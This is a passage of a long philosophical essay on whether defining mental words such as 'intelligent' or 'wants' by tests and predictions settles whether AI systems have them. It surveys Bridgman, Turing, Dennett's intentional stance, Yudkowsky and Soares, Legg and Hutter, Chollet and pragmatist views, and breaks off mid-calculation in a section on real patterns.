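# Operationalism about mental terms in AI: does treating a system as intelligent settle whether it is?

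## What it means to define a mental word by what it predicts

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often explain words such as "intelligent", "understands" and "wants" by a test that a system can pass, or by the predictions that the word lets an observer make. For example, someone playing against a chess program can use the sentence "the program wants to protect its queen" to guess what the program will do when a bishop threatens the queen. The sentence also has the form of a report about the program, like "the program runs on four processors". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether guessing correctly is any evidence that the report is true. Some of the terms they use come from a debate about the word "length" that began in physics in the 1920s.

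### Three meanings of one sentence

Someone who says that a chess engine wants to protect its queen may be defining what those words mean. Suppose a programmer who compares engines announces that an engine "wants to protect its queen" if it saves the queen in at least 95 of 100 prepared positions. An engine that saves it in 97 then wants to protect its queen by the programmer's definition, and nothing found later in the code can show otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly defined an intentional system, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), as one whose behaviour somebody can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett called doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs misplaced, since his definition did not say that it had any.

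Most players use the sentence less formally, as a rule of thumb. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent did better to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett coined the name "intentional stance" for this policy. He added that the calculation was the same whether the opponent spoke of the computer's beliefs or of "Intentional whatnots". The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), gave reasons for talking this way even about a program whose complete listing one has. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, a simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly to be useful, and a programmer may find a fault sooner by asking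 which false belief the program has than by reading the code. If the sentence stops working in the endgame, a player who treats it as a rule of thumb can drop it, having been wrong only about the next move.

The speaker may also be making a claim about what the engine has. Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, examined a remark that Dennett had heard from the designer of one chess program about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Cummins asked what might be going on in a program that earned it, and described several possibilities:

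- The program considers its pieces in order, from the lowest rated to the highest, and scores moves partly for aggressiveness. Few opening moves score well on that measure, so the search passes on to the queen too soon.
- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights.
- The programmer has written an instruction to bring the queen out early, and the program executes it.

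Cummins denied that even the program with the explicit instruction believes it should bring its queen out. The program keeps a record of where the pieces stand and can use that record as a premise in its reasoning. It has no such record of the instruction, which it follows much as a rubber band follows the rule of stretching when pulled. A good opponent who relies on the designer's remark will do about equally well against all of these programs. Cummins's standard for belief is open to dispute, but his cases show that a person can mean more by such a remark than the predictions it yields, and can be wrong about the rest while still winning the game.

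The ontological question is whether a system has a given property or state, as opposed to whether it is useful to speak as if it had. The programmer's definition settles this question, but only in the sense the programmer has just given the word. The player's rule of thumb does not address it. McCarthy drew a related distinction between two conditions for ascribing a belief or a want to a machine. He wrote that the ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His standard for legitimacy was fairly low, since he was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.

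### Operational definitions and operationalism

The programmer's rule about 95 positions in 100 is an operational definition, which defines a word by a procedure for checking whether it applies. Scientists often use such definitions. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Tolman did not deny that hunger was a subjective feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment.

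Operationalism is a stronger doctrine, which holds that the procedures for applying a term are its whole meaning. Its best-known statement comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new measures before he could tell what pressures he had reached. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that any concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

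Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the far end falls, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts the repetitions. This is impractical for a large tract of land, so a surveyor measures a single base line with a tape, sights distant points from its two ends, and calculates the remaining distances from the angles. Because those angles are between beams of light, the calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the beams obey Euclid's geometry. An astronomer can measure the distance to the moon without a rod, by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman concluded that the rod and the light beam define two concepts, "tactual" length and "optical" length, which strictly ought to have different names. He said physicists keep the single name because the two procedures have so far given the same numbers wherever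 both can be carried out, but he warned that more accurate instruments might one day reveal a difference.

The usual objection is that physicists have one concept of length and several ways of measuring it, and that a theory of light and geometry explains why the measurements agree. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that if each procedure defined its own concept, science would split into endless lengths and temperatures and lose the simple, unified account of nature it aims for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reply, Bridgman accepted that different procedures may well measure the same aspect of reality, but held that somebody has to demonstrate this before anyone relies on it.

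The objection looks right for length, since the theory connecting the different ways of measuring it has survived many checks. Bridgman's caution has more force for mental words. Suppose one researcher tests whether a system understands a story by asking it questions, and another by having it act on what the story says. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, which encourages everybody to speak of understanding as a single thing. A machine may pass the first test and fail the second. Bridgman warned that when people apply a concept outside the domain in which they first defined it, the old procedures may no longer be available or may no longer agree, and the familiar word will hide the change. No theory as well established as optics explains why different tests for understanding should agree in a machine.

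A person can use an operational definition without accepting operationalism. Tolman plainly did not think that "hungry" means "unfed for a certain number of hours". The historian and philosopher of psychology Uljana Feest has argued that psychologists who offered such definitions were giving partial and provisional specifications of their usage, by saying which observable signs they took to indicate the thing they were studying. Anyone who asks whether a test is good has to agree with Feest, because if the test were the word's whole meaning, it would be valid automatically. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and the term makes sense only if the property is something more than the score.

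Strict operationalism has few defenders. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his claim about synonymy went too far when readers took it out of context. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* that the claim "cannot be taken literally". The strict doctrine is still useful as a reference point because it gives a drastic answer to the ontological question. Bridgman argued that absolute time is meaningless, rather than nonexistent, because every procedure for measuring time is a relative one. A strict operationalist about "thinks" would likewise call it meaningless to ask whether a machine that passes the agreed test really thinks.

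### Instrumentalism and behaviourism

Instrumentalism is easy to confuse with operationalism. It is the view that we should judge a way of talking by how well it helps us predict things, not by whether it describes what exists. An instrumentalist about the engine's wants doesn't need a theory of what "want" means. The word can keep its ordinary meaning, and the instrumentalist claims only that applying it to the engine helps us predict what the engine will do.

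The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes a loose sense of behaviourism from a strict one. In the loose sense, a behaviourist is anyone who demands behavioural evidence before ascribing a mental state, and hardly anybody objects to that. In the strict sense, behaviourism is a family of doctrines. According to some of them, psychology should study behaviour and explain it by the environment, without ultimately appealing to events in the mind. Analytical behaviourism, which is a doctrine about language, comes closest to defining a mental word by what it predicts. On this view, to say that a person believes something is to say how that person tends to behave in various situations.

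Critics objected that a mental state predicts behaviour only in combination with other mental states. A person who believes that she has a dental appointment at two o'clock will arrive at two, provided that she wants to keep it, so a behavioural definition of the belief has to mention a desire. The same difficulty arises with chess engines. "The engine wants to protect its queen" predicts a retreat only when the engine has, so to speak, noticed the threat. A player who thinks that the engine has overlooked the threatening bishop will predict something else. The analytical behaviourist can try to translate a whole group of mental words at once. Dennett accepted the circularity as unavoidable, and held that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other and are constrained only by observed regularities, the system's needs and the assumption that it is well designed. On either approach,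 a single mental word does not yield predictions on its own. An operational definition avoids the difficulty by fixing one procedure in advance, but it covers only the situations that the procedure includes.

### Predicting the world and predicting the system

The phrase "intelligence as prediction" conflates two things. A system may predict the world well, as a weather program does when it forecasts rain, or an observer may predict the system well, as a chess player does when she foresees that her computer opponent will retreat its queen. An observer who predicts a system by treating it as intelligent or as having goals is adopting what can be called a predictive stance.

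We can sometimes predict a system by ascribing desires to it even though it predicts nothing itself, and a system that predicts well may not be one we understand better by ascribing desires to it. Anybody can predict a simple thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, although the thermostat forecasts nothing. A program that computes tide tables forecasts the sea very well, but ascribing desires to it gains us little. A system's ability to look ahead can even make it harder to predict. Dennett pointed out that a chess player's predictions may fail because the player is worse than the computer at finding the best move. An engine that looks further ahead is therefore harder to predict move by move, even if its opponent grows more confident about who will win.

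A definition of intelligence as skill at forecasting refers to a capacity of the system, while a definition by the success of a predictive stance also involves an observer. An examiner can score a weather program's forecasts against the weather without asking how anyone explains the program. But on Dennett's definition, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer explains and predicts its behaviour.

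Both kinds of prediction occur with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. The model is trained to predict text, and a user can predict the model's replies by imagining a knowledgeable and obliging person. The model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people, adjusting billions of numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model repeatedly selects a likely piece and adds it to the text. Developers usually train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, until it answers like a helpful assistant. People often write "I think", "I was hoping" and "I had no idea", so a program that continues human text well will produce these phrases where a person would. Training rewards the phrases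 whether or not anything in the program amounts to a belief or a hope. So when a chatbot writes "I believe", the words alone are poor evidence that it has a belief, and equally poor evidence that it has none.

### The question and four answers to it

If treating a mental word as true of a system predicts the system's behavior well, what that shows about whether the word is true of it may depend on the word. "Intelligent" comes fairly close to naming a capacity, which performance can reveal, whereas "wants" and "understands" seem to many people to concern how the performance comes about.

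Four answers have serious defenders. The first is to replace the question with a test, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950 with a test of conversation, and to use the result in place of an answer to the original question. The second, interpretivism, holds that a good deal follows from successful prediction, because to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpretable as a rational agent that has them. The third treats the predictive stance as a tool, whose success justifies its use but leaves open whether the system really has beliefs and desires. The fourth, realism about inner states in the narrow sense used here, holds that whether a system believes, wants or understands depends at least partly on the process inside it, so successful prediction from outside is at most evidence about that process.

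## The case for replacing the question with a test or a prediction

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and within a paragraph replaced it with a closely related one that he could state in fairly unambiguous words. He chose not to define "machine" and "think" by their normal use because, he wrote, it would then be hard to avoid the conclusion that a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd.

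### The imitation game

The new question concerns a game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, notes that the version with a man and a woman sets the standard for passing, since the machine has to cause as many mistakes as the man does.

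Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant. Even perfect artificial skin would not make a machine think any better. The questions can range over almost any subject. In his specimen exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764, giving 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a slip like that would help a machine pass for a person. The game doesn't require anyone to know what goes on inside the machine, and Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work because the methods used to build them were largely experimental. Today's language models fit that description well.

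Turing claimed less for the game than people often suppose. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does, and so would fail the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does pass. He also did not offer a pass as proof of consciousness. He granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but held that one could answer his question without solving it.

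Copeland concludes that Turing was proposing a criterion for thinking, not a definition. If "thinking" meant passing Turing's test, no machine could, by definition, think and still fail it. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a complete table of stored responses, which is hardly what we ordinarily mean by thinking. Copeland answers that this counts against a definition, which has to hold in every imaginable world, but not against a criterion for real machines, because no real machine could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time.

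Later in the paper, Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Calling the question meaningless suggests a stronger view, and a strict operationalist could have written it. But Turing could hardly have thought so highly of the objection about unhumanlike thinking if he had believed that "thinking" meant nothing apart from the game. Copeland's reading fits the paper better, although it doesn't explain why Turing called the question meaningless.

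### What the tests test

Psychologists had met a similar problem a generation earlier, when the American army gave intelligence tests to large numbers of recruits. The journalist Walter Lippmann warned in *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922) that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule. The psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), defined intelligence as "what the tests test", which became the best-known operational definition in psychology.

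Boring based this definition on two observations. People who take the same test twice get about the same score, and a different test ranks them in roughly the same order. The tests were evidently measuring something, and he proposed to call it "intelligence" for the time being. He called the definition narrow, regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, and said the definition should stand until further observation allowed them to extend it. He began extending it in the same article. The correlations between tests suggested to him that many abilities share a common factor. He compared this factor to power in physics, the amount of work something can do in a given time. Since he expected to learn more about what the tests measure, he was not a strict operationalist either.

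Much of Boring's article concerns what happens when readers forget the narrow sense of "intelligence". The army's psychologists had reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring replied that one capacity stops growing in adolescence, much as height stops at about twenty, while skill and knowledge keep growing. Some competent army surgeons had scored low. He also held that a maze tests some special ability of an animal, and he would not count it as an intelligence test until somebody had shown that it correlates with the common factor. The same caution applies to machines, because their scores on different tests may not correlate as people's do.

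### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

A prediction can replace a test score. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, asked what he was predicting when he believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was a highly intelligent chess player. He could not predict Kasparov's moves. He could only guess the best move from his own modest knowledge of chess, and he would have guessed the same way for "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster who was never in the running for world champion. Yet he believed that Kasparov would beat Mr. G. That belief predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against it.

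Yudkowsky compared this to riding to the airport with a friend in a city he did not know. He could not predict each turn the friend would make, but he was confident enough that they would arrive to get into the car. If the friend had lived in a different part of the city, the turns would have been different, but he would still have predicted that they would reach the airport. He had to know that the friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route, and knew the streets to make that prediction.

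Such a belief contains information that probabilities for individual moves leave out. Suppose that before each of Kasparov's moves an observer writes down a probability for every legal move, and that the best move always gets 20%. A second player then picks moves by drawing at random from the observer's lists. At each move the observer is exactly as unsure of this player as of Kasparov. But the random player finds the best move only one time in five, and finds it 40 times running with a probability of 0.2^40, or about 1 in 10^28. Winning a game doesn't require 40 perfect moves, but against any competent opponent the random player will blunder long before the end. The observer knows that Kasparov, unlike the random player, will probably play whichever move turns out to be strong.

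Other systems besides chess champions also reach predictable outcomes by unpredictable steps. Yudkowsky found "intelligence" too narrow a word for this pattern and preferred "optimization process", which also covers natural selection. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature all winter without predicting when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A pinball also reaches the bottom of the table by an unpredictable path, but it resembles Kasparov less. Its movements follow from gravity, and if somebody raises the hole, the ball will not find a way up to it. Predicting only the outcome therefore doesn't distinguish a chess champion from a heating system. Someone who defines intelligence this way can reply that the two differ in degree, because the champion overcomes harder obstacles and succeeds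 in more varied situations.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later defined intelligence by what the system itself does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all are engines because each turns some other kind of energy into motion. Likewise, they call anything intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. The stock market predicts within a narrow domain, since today's share price is about as good a guess at tomorrow's as anyone has. The chess program Stockfish steers chessboards into positions where it has given checkmate.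 The stock market and Stockfish have little in common inside with each other or with a human brain.

Prediction suits this kind of definition because one can score it against what happens. Suppose a program is 80% sure the sky will be blue, and its developer rewards it with points equal to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports 80% for blue and 20% for not blue, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which omits the second term.) If it claims to be certain of blue, it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 points, so training by this rule teaches it to exaggerate its confidence.

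The developer can fix this by instead using the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome as the score. The honest report then scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50 on average. A claim of certainty scores minus infinity whenever it is wrong, so its average is also minus infinity.

| Reported chance of blue (true belief 80%) | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
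|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.53 |

This holds for any belief. If the program believes p and reports q, its average logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Some other rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithm does so while giving the same total however the questions are divided. For example, suppose a program gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground a probability of 0.5 if the sky is blue. If the sky turns out blue and the ground dry, its total score on the two questions is −0.223 − 0.693 = −0.916, which is the logarithm of 0.4, the probability it gave to both together. They conclude that two minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, since there is only one reality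 to predict.

Skill at steering brings no such agreement, because two equally able generals can be trying to win the same war for opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares support the division between prediction and steering with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the theorem is that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either wasteful or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which specifies how the outcomes trade off against each other. The utility function can favour any outcomes. The theorem is about how such a thing can be described, and they do not infer from it that an AI contains separate modules for predicting and steering. They add that good prediction requires steering, since a physicist who wants to predict something may first have to plan an experiment and find stronger magnets for it.

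Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six definitions and arrived at a similar pair. He judged that definitions based on predictive ability explain a great deal and are practical to test, but leave out how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. He therefore added the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

Measuring how well a system steers requires knowing its goal. The rules of chess specify Stockfish's goal, but few systems have such rules. According to *Rich Sutton*, a set of reading notes by Andy Matuschak, the AI researcher Richard Sutton addressed this problem in 2016 by borrowing from Dennett. Sutton called a system goal-seeking if an observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Thinking about a thermostat's goal is more useful to the person who lives with it, but a technician repairing it is better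 off thinking about its parts. On this account, even a definition based on what the system does relies partly on a predictive stance. Elsewhere, Soares avoids relying on an observer by using "want" in a behaviourist sense, to mean bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on their use of "intelligence". "Words are just words," they write, and they ask only that readers take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial prediction and steering", not consciousness or likeness to humans. This definition is enough for their book, which is about what very capable systems would do to the world. A person who plays Stockfish, for example, will lose whether or not it really wants to win.

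### Scoring performance and scoring learning

Researchers have long measured intelligence by success at reaching goals. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who in 1976 measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite difficulties in its environment. It objects that this treats intelligence as nothing more than intelligent behaviour.

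Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea its best-known mathematical form in 2007. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, quote their informal version, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal measure is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, considered only as a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed and every reward it has received.
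- μ is an environment, meaning any computable process that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum runs over all of them.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

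Anyone who applies Υ has to approximate it, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The measure also ignores how an agent chooses its actions, so two agents that always act alike get the same score. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that the measure fits some systems poorly, such as image generators, which often have no clear environment or reward.

François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one learns a game in ten rounds while the other takes ten million to reach the same standard, the first is more intelligent by this definition, although they now play equally well. In each puzzle of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees a few examples of an unfamiliar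 rule and must apply it to a new case.

The two definitions can rank the same system differently. Suppose a developer with unlimited memory stores good strategies for an enormous list of simple environments. The weights in Legg and Hutter's sum add up to a finite total, so a long enough finite list can cover 99% of it. The program follows the stored strategy for whichever environment best matches its first few observations. Its Υ will be high, but it will do badly by Chollet's definition, because the developer supplied nearly all of its skill and it learns nothing in environments that are not on the list. A second program might learn any new board game in a few rounds but be useless at everything else. It would rank high by Chollet's definition, at least for board games, and low on Υ.

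Ng, who defines intelligence by how well a system can produce new examples of a concept from given ones, similarly separates learning from performance. His example is a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness. It can no longer learn, but Ng still counts it as intelligent at the kinds of problem it consistently solves.

### One capacity or several

A single number such as Υ makes sense only if we can compare success in different environments and add it up. Oldenburg and colleagues call the view behind such measures intelligence realism. It holds that intelligence is one universal capacity, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. This view is separate from realism about inner states. Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, is realist about intelligence but does not depend on what happens inside the agent. Intelligence pluralism holds that there are many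 capacities, each tied to its own environment, with no common scale. Oldenburg and colleagues regard the two views as ends of a spectrum, and think most AI researchers hold some version of one or the other without saying so.

One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist can say that the ant and a forest animal are solving the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that the analyst made up the common problem afterwards.

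Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at navigation, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first system has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.50. If navigation counts double, the second does, 0.53 to 0.43. Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the weights by giving simpler environments more weight, but a pluralist will ask why simplicity should decide what counts as intelligent.

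According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists and pluralists interpret even the same measurements differently. When larger models improve smoothly across many tasks, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees models getting better at particular benchmarks. They also describe a problem with pluralism: if every strategy that lets a species survive in its niche counts as intelligence, the word applies to almost everything, and calling something intelligent explains very little. Replacing "Is it intelligent?" with a test therefore settles less than it seems to, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how to weight them, and people who disagree about what intelligence is will choose differently.

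### Judging definitions by their use

One response is to stop looking for the correct definition. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence, and points out that such concepts determine what researchers try to explain, what they count as evidence and how they measure progress. Researchers who use Chollet's definition, for instance, look for puzzles that nobody has trained a system on.

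Chen takes a standard for choosing between definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when someone replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is right. He wanted the replacement to be exact, simple, fruitful for science and reasonably similar to the old concept. Zoologists, for example, replaced the old concept of fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one that supports more general laws. The similarity requirement rules out replacements that are too far from the old concept. Chen remarks that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but nobody would accept the definition.

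*Position: Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences*, a paper accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, defends this attitude more broadly. It draws on pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that judges ideas by what follows from using them. The paper rejects the assumption that science reveals ultimate truths about such things as intelligence, and it also rejects quietism, which dismisses metaphysical puzzles as useless. It recommends that researchers first clarify the different things a loaded word may mean, and then invent questions about them that experiments can answer.

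For the question "Do language models really understand?", the first step is to separate the capacities that people bundle under "understanding", such as recall, abstraction, causal reasoning and generalisation. The second step is to ask, for example, which failures would distinguish shallow pattern matching from robust abstraction, and which structures inside the model support the behaviour. For "intelligence", the paper presents Chollet's definition alongside Legg and Hutter's and several others without calling any of them the correct one. It asks what each helps researchers do, for instance whether it suggests a benchmark, exposes failures or predicts behaviour.

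Critics can object that a definition may be useful for a particular purpose without answering the original question. For example, a test for abstraction may help an engineer build better models, but someone who wondered whether those models understand can accept all of the engineer's results and still be unsure.

Pragmatists have several replies. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) holds that a concept needs practical consequences to have any meaning, and that two concepts with the same practical consequences are effectively one. On this view, if all the behavioural evidence fits the claim that an agent understands, we should accept the claim, and no further question remains. *Large Language Models* (2023) argues that we have no access to "real" understanding in other people either. We attribute mental states to them mainly because doing so hides complexity, lets us predict what they will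 do and helps us get what we want, and we can attribute mental states to machines for the same reasons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further. It follows the philosopher Richard Rorty in denying that beliefs are ever justified by corresponding to reality. If so, the critic has no standard for saying that a machine lacks something.

The comparison with other people is weaker than it looks. Other people have brains and upbringings much like our own, so we have a reason to think that similar behaviour has similar causes in them. We lack that reason for a machine. The argument from practical consequences depends on what counts as a consequence. An opponent could treat all the chess programs Cummins described alike, but a programmer who wanted to stop them bringing out the queen early would have to change different code in each. What goes on inside a system therefore has practical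 consequences too, and the ICML paper's discussion of internal structures suggests that pragmatists can accept this.

Pragmatists and realists about inner states can run many of the same experiments. The realist's objection to replacing the question with a test still has force for two systems that no possible observation, from outside or inside, could tell apart. The pragmatist thinks there is nothing left to ask about them, while the realist thinks one might understand and the other not, even if nobody could ever find out.

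## The view that being predictable as a rational agent is having a mind

Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpretable as a rational agent, so they think behavioural evidence can answer the original question about a machine. In 1971 Dennett avoided saying that a chess computer really has beliefs, but in *True Believers* (1981) he argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

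### Three stances

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from what the thing is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this to predict what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to the physical stance.

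The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves its wants if its beliefs are true.

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the example of a dehydrated animal that can see water nearby. An observer ascribes to it a desire to drink and a belief that there is water there, and predicts that it will move towards the water. If the animal also believes that a predator is waiting there, the prediction changes. The observer cannot predict how fast the animal will move or which route it will take.

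Dennett gave rules for the second and third steps. An observer should ascribe to a system belief in all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. People in a room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but they rarely know it because they do not care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also believes, truly, that he is sitting in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The basic desires are for things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and most other desires are for means to these. Language allows much more specific desires, such as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy. The observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then assumes less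 rationality as the circumstances require.

According to Dennett, this strategy works on people almost all the time, and on most other mammals most of the time. He also applied it to clams, chess computers and thermostats, and described an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. Frankish explains that Dennett added a principle of parsimony to limit such cases. An observer should take the intentional stance only if it gives predictions that are not feasible from the other two stances, and should not ascribe beliefs more specific than the predictions need. A thermostat cannot tell a room from anything else, so even someone who treats it as a simple believer should say at most that it believes something is too much of something, not that it believes the room is too hot.

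### Why this is not the "mere tool" reading

Many readers have taken Dennett to mean that beliefs are only a convenient fiction. The PhilPapers index's summary of one of his books describes the intentional stance as "essentially a heuristic". Some of his early writing invited this reading. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stephen Stich (2011) quotes him as relegating beliefs and desires to the role of "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus", and calls him a self-professed instrumentalist.

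Stich also retold Dennett's story of two robots that imitate a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as one likes. Sally's program gives the same outputs as Ruth's for the same inputs but computes them differently, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Anyone who can predict Mary's actions from her beliefs and desires can use the same beliefs and desires to predict Ruth's and Sally's. An instrumentalist can conclude that ascribing these beliefs and desires to all three is useful but doesn't show whether any of them has them. An interpretivist concludes that all three have the beliefs.

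*True Believers* supports the interpretivist conclusion. Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and can confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts. He thought philosophers were wrong to treat two other views as the only choices. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an internal fact, like whether the person has a virus, and an outside observer can only make good guesses about it. On the second, it is like whether the person has style or talent, and the answer depends on what one is interested in. Dennett wrote that he had been arguing for his own view since 1971, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the passages Stich quotes. The later papers are clearer about his position, and interpretivists have mostly followed them.

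Defenders of this position have to explain why predicting a system successfully should tell us anything about it. Dennett compared the intentional stance with astrology. If astrology predicted some people's lives, we could call those people "astrological systems", and we would want to know why the method worked on them. So far as anyone knows, there are no such people. The intentional stance does work on people, so something about them must make it work.

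### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that the intentional stance works because of a pattern in the behaviour itself. He had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than parts of objects. Some critics replied that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others that they are obviously real. Dennett pointed out that one can define any number of such points, such as the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he had ever lost. He thought centres of gravity should be taken more seriously than the lost-sock centre because they help to represent real forces.

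To say when a pattern is real, he borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself, and it has a pattern if a shorter description exists. Suppose a string of 10,000 binary digits alternates ten 1s with ten 0s, and a machine then flips 1% of the digits at random. Somebody who sends the string digit by digit needs 10,000 bits. Somebody who knows the rule can send the rule, which is short, and then the positions of the 100 or so errors. It takes about 13.3 bits to pick out one position among 10,000, so a plain list of the errors takes about 1,330 bits. The order of the list carries no information, and a code that takes advantage of this needs only

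10,000 × (−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99) ≈ 810 bits.

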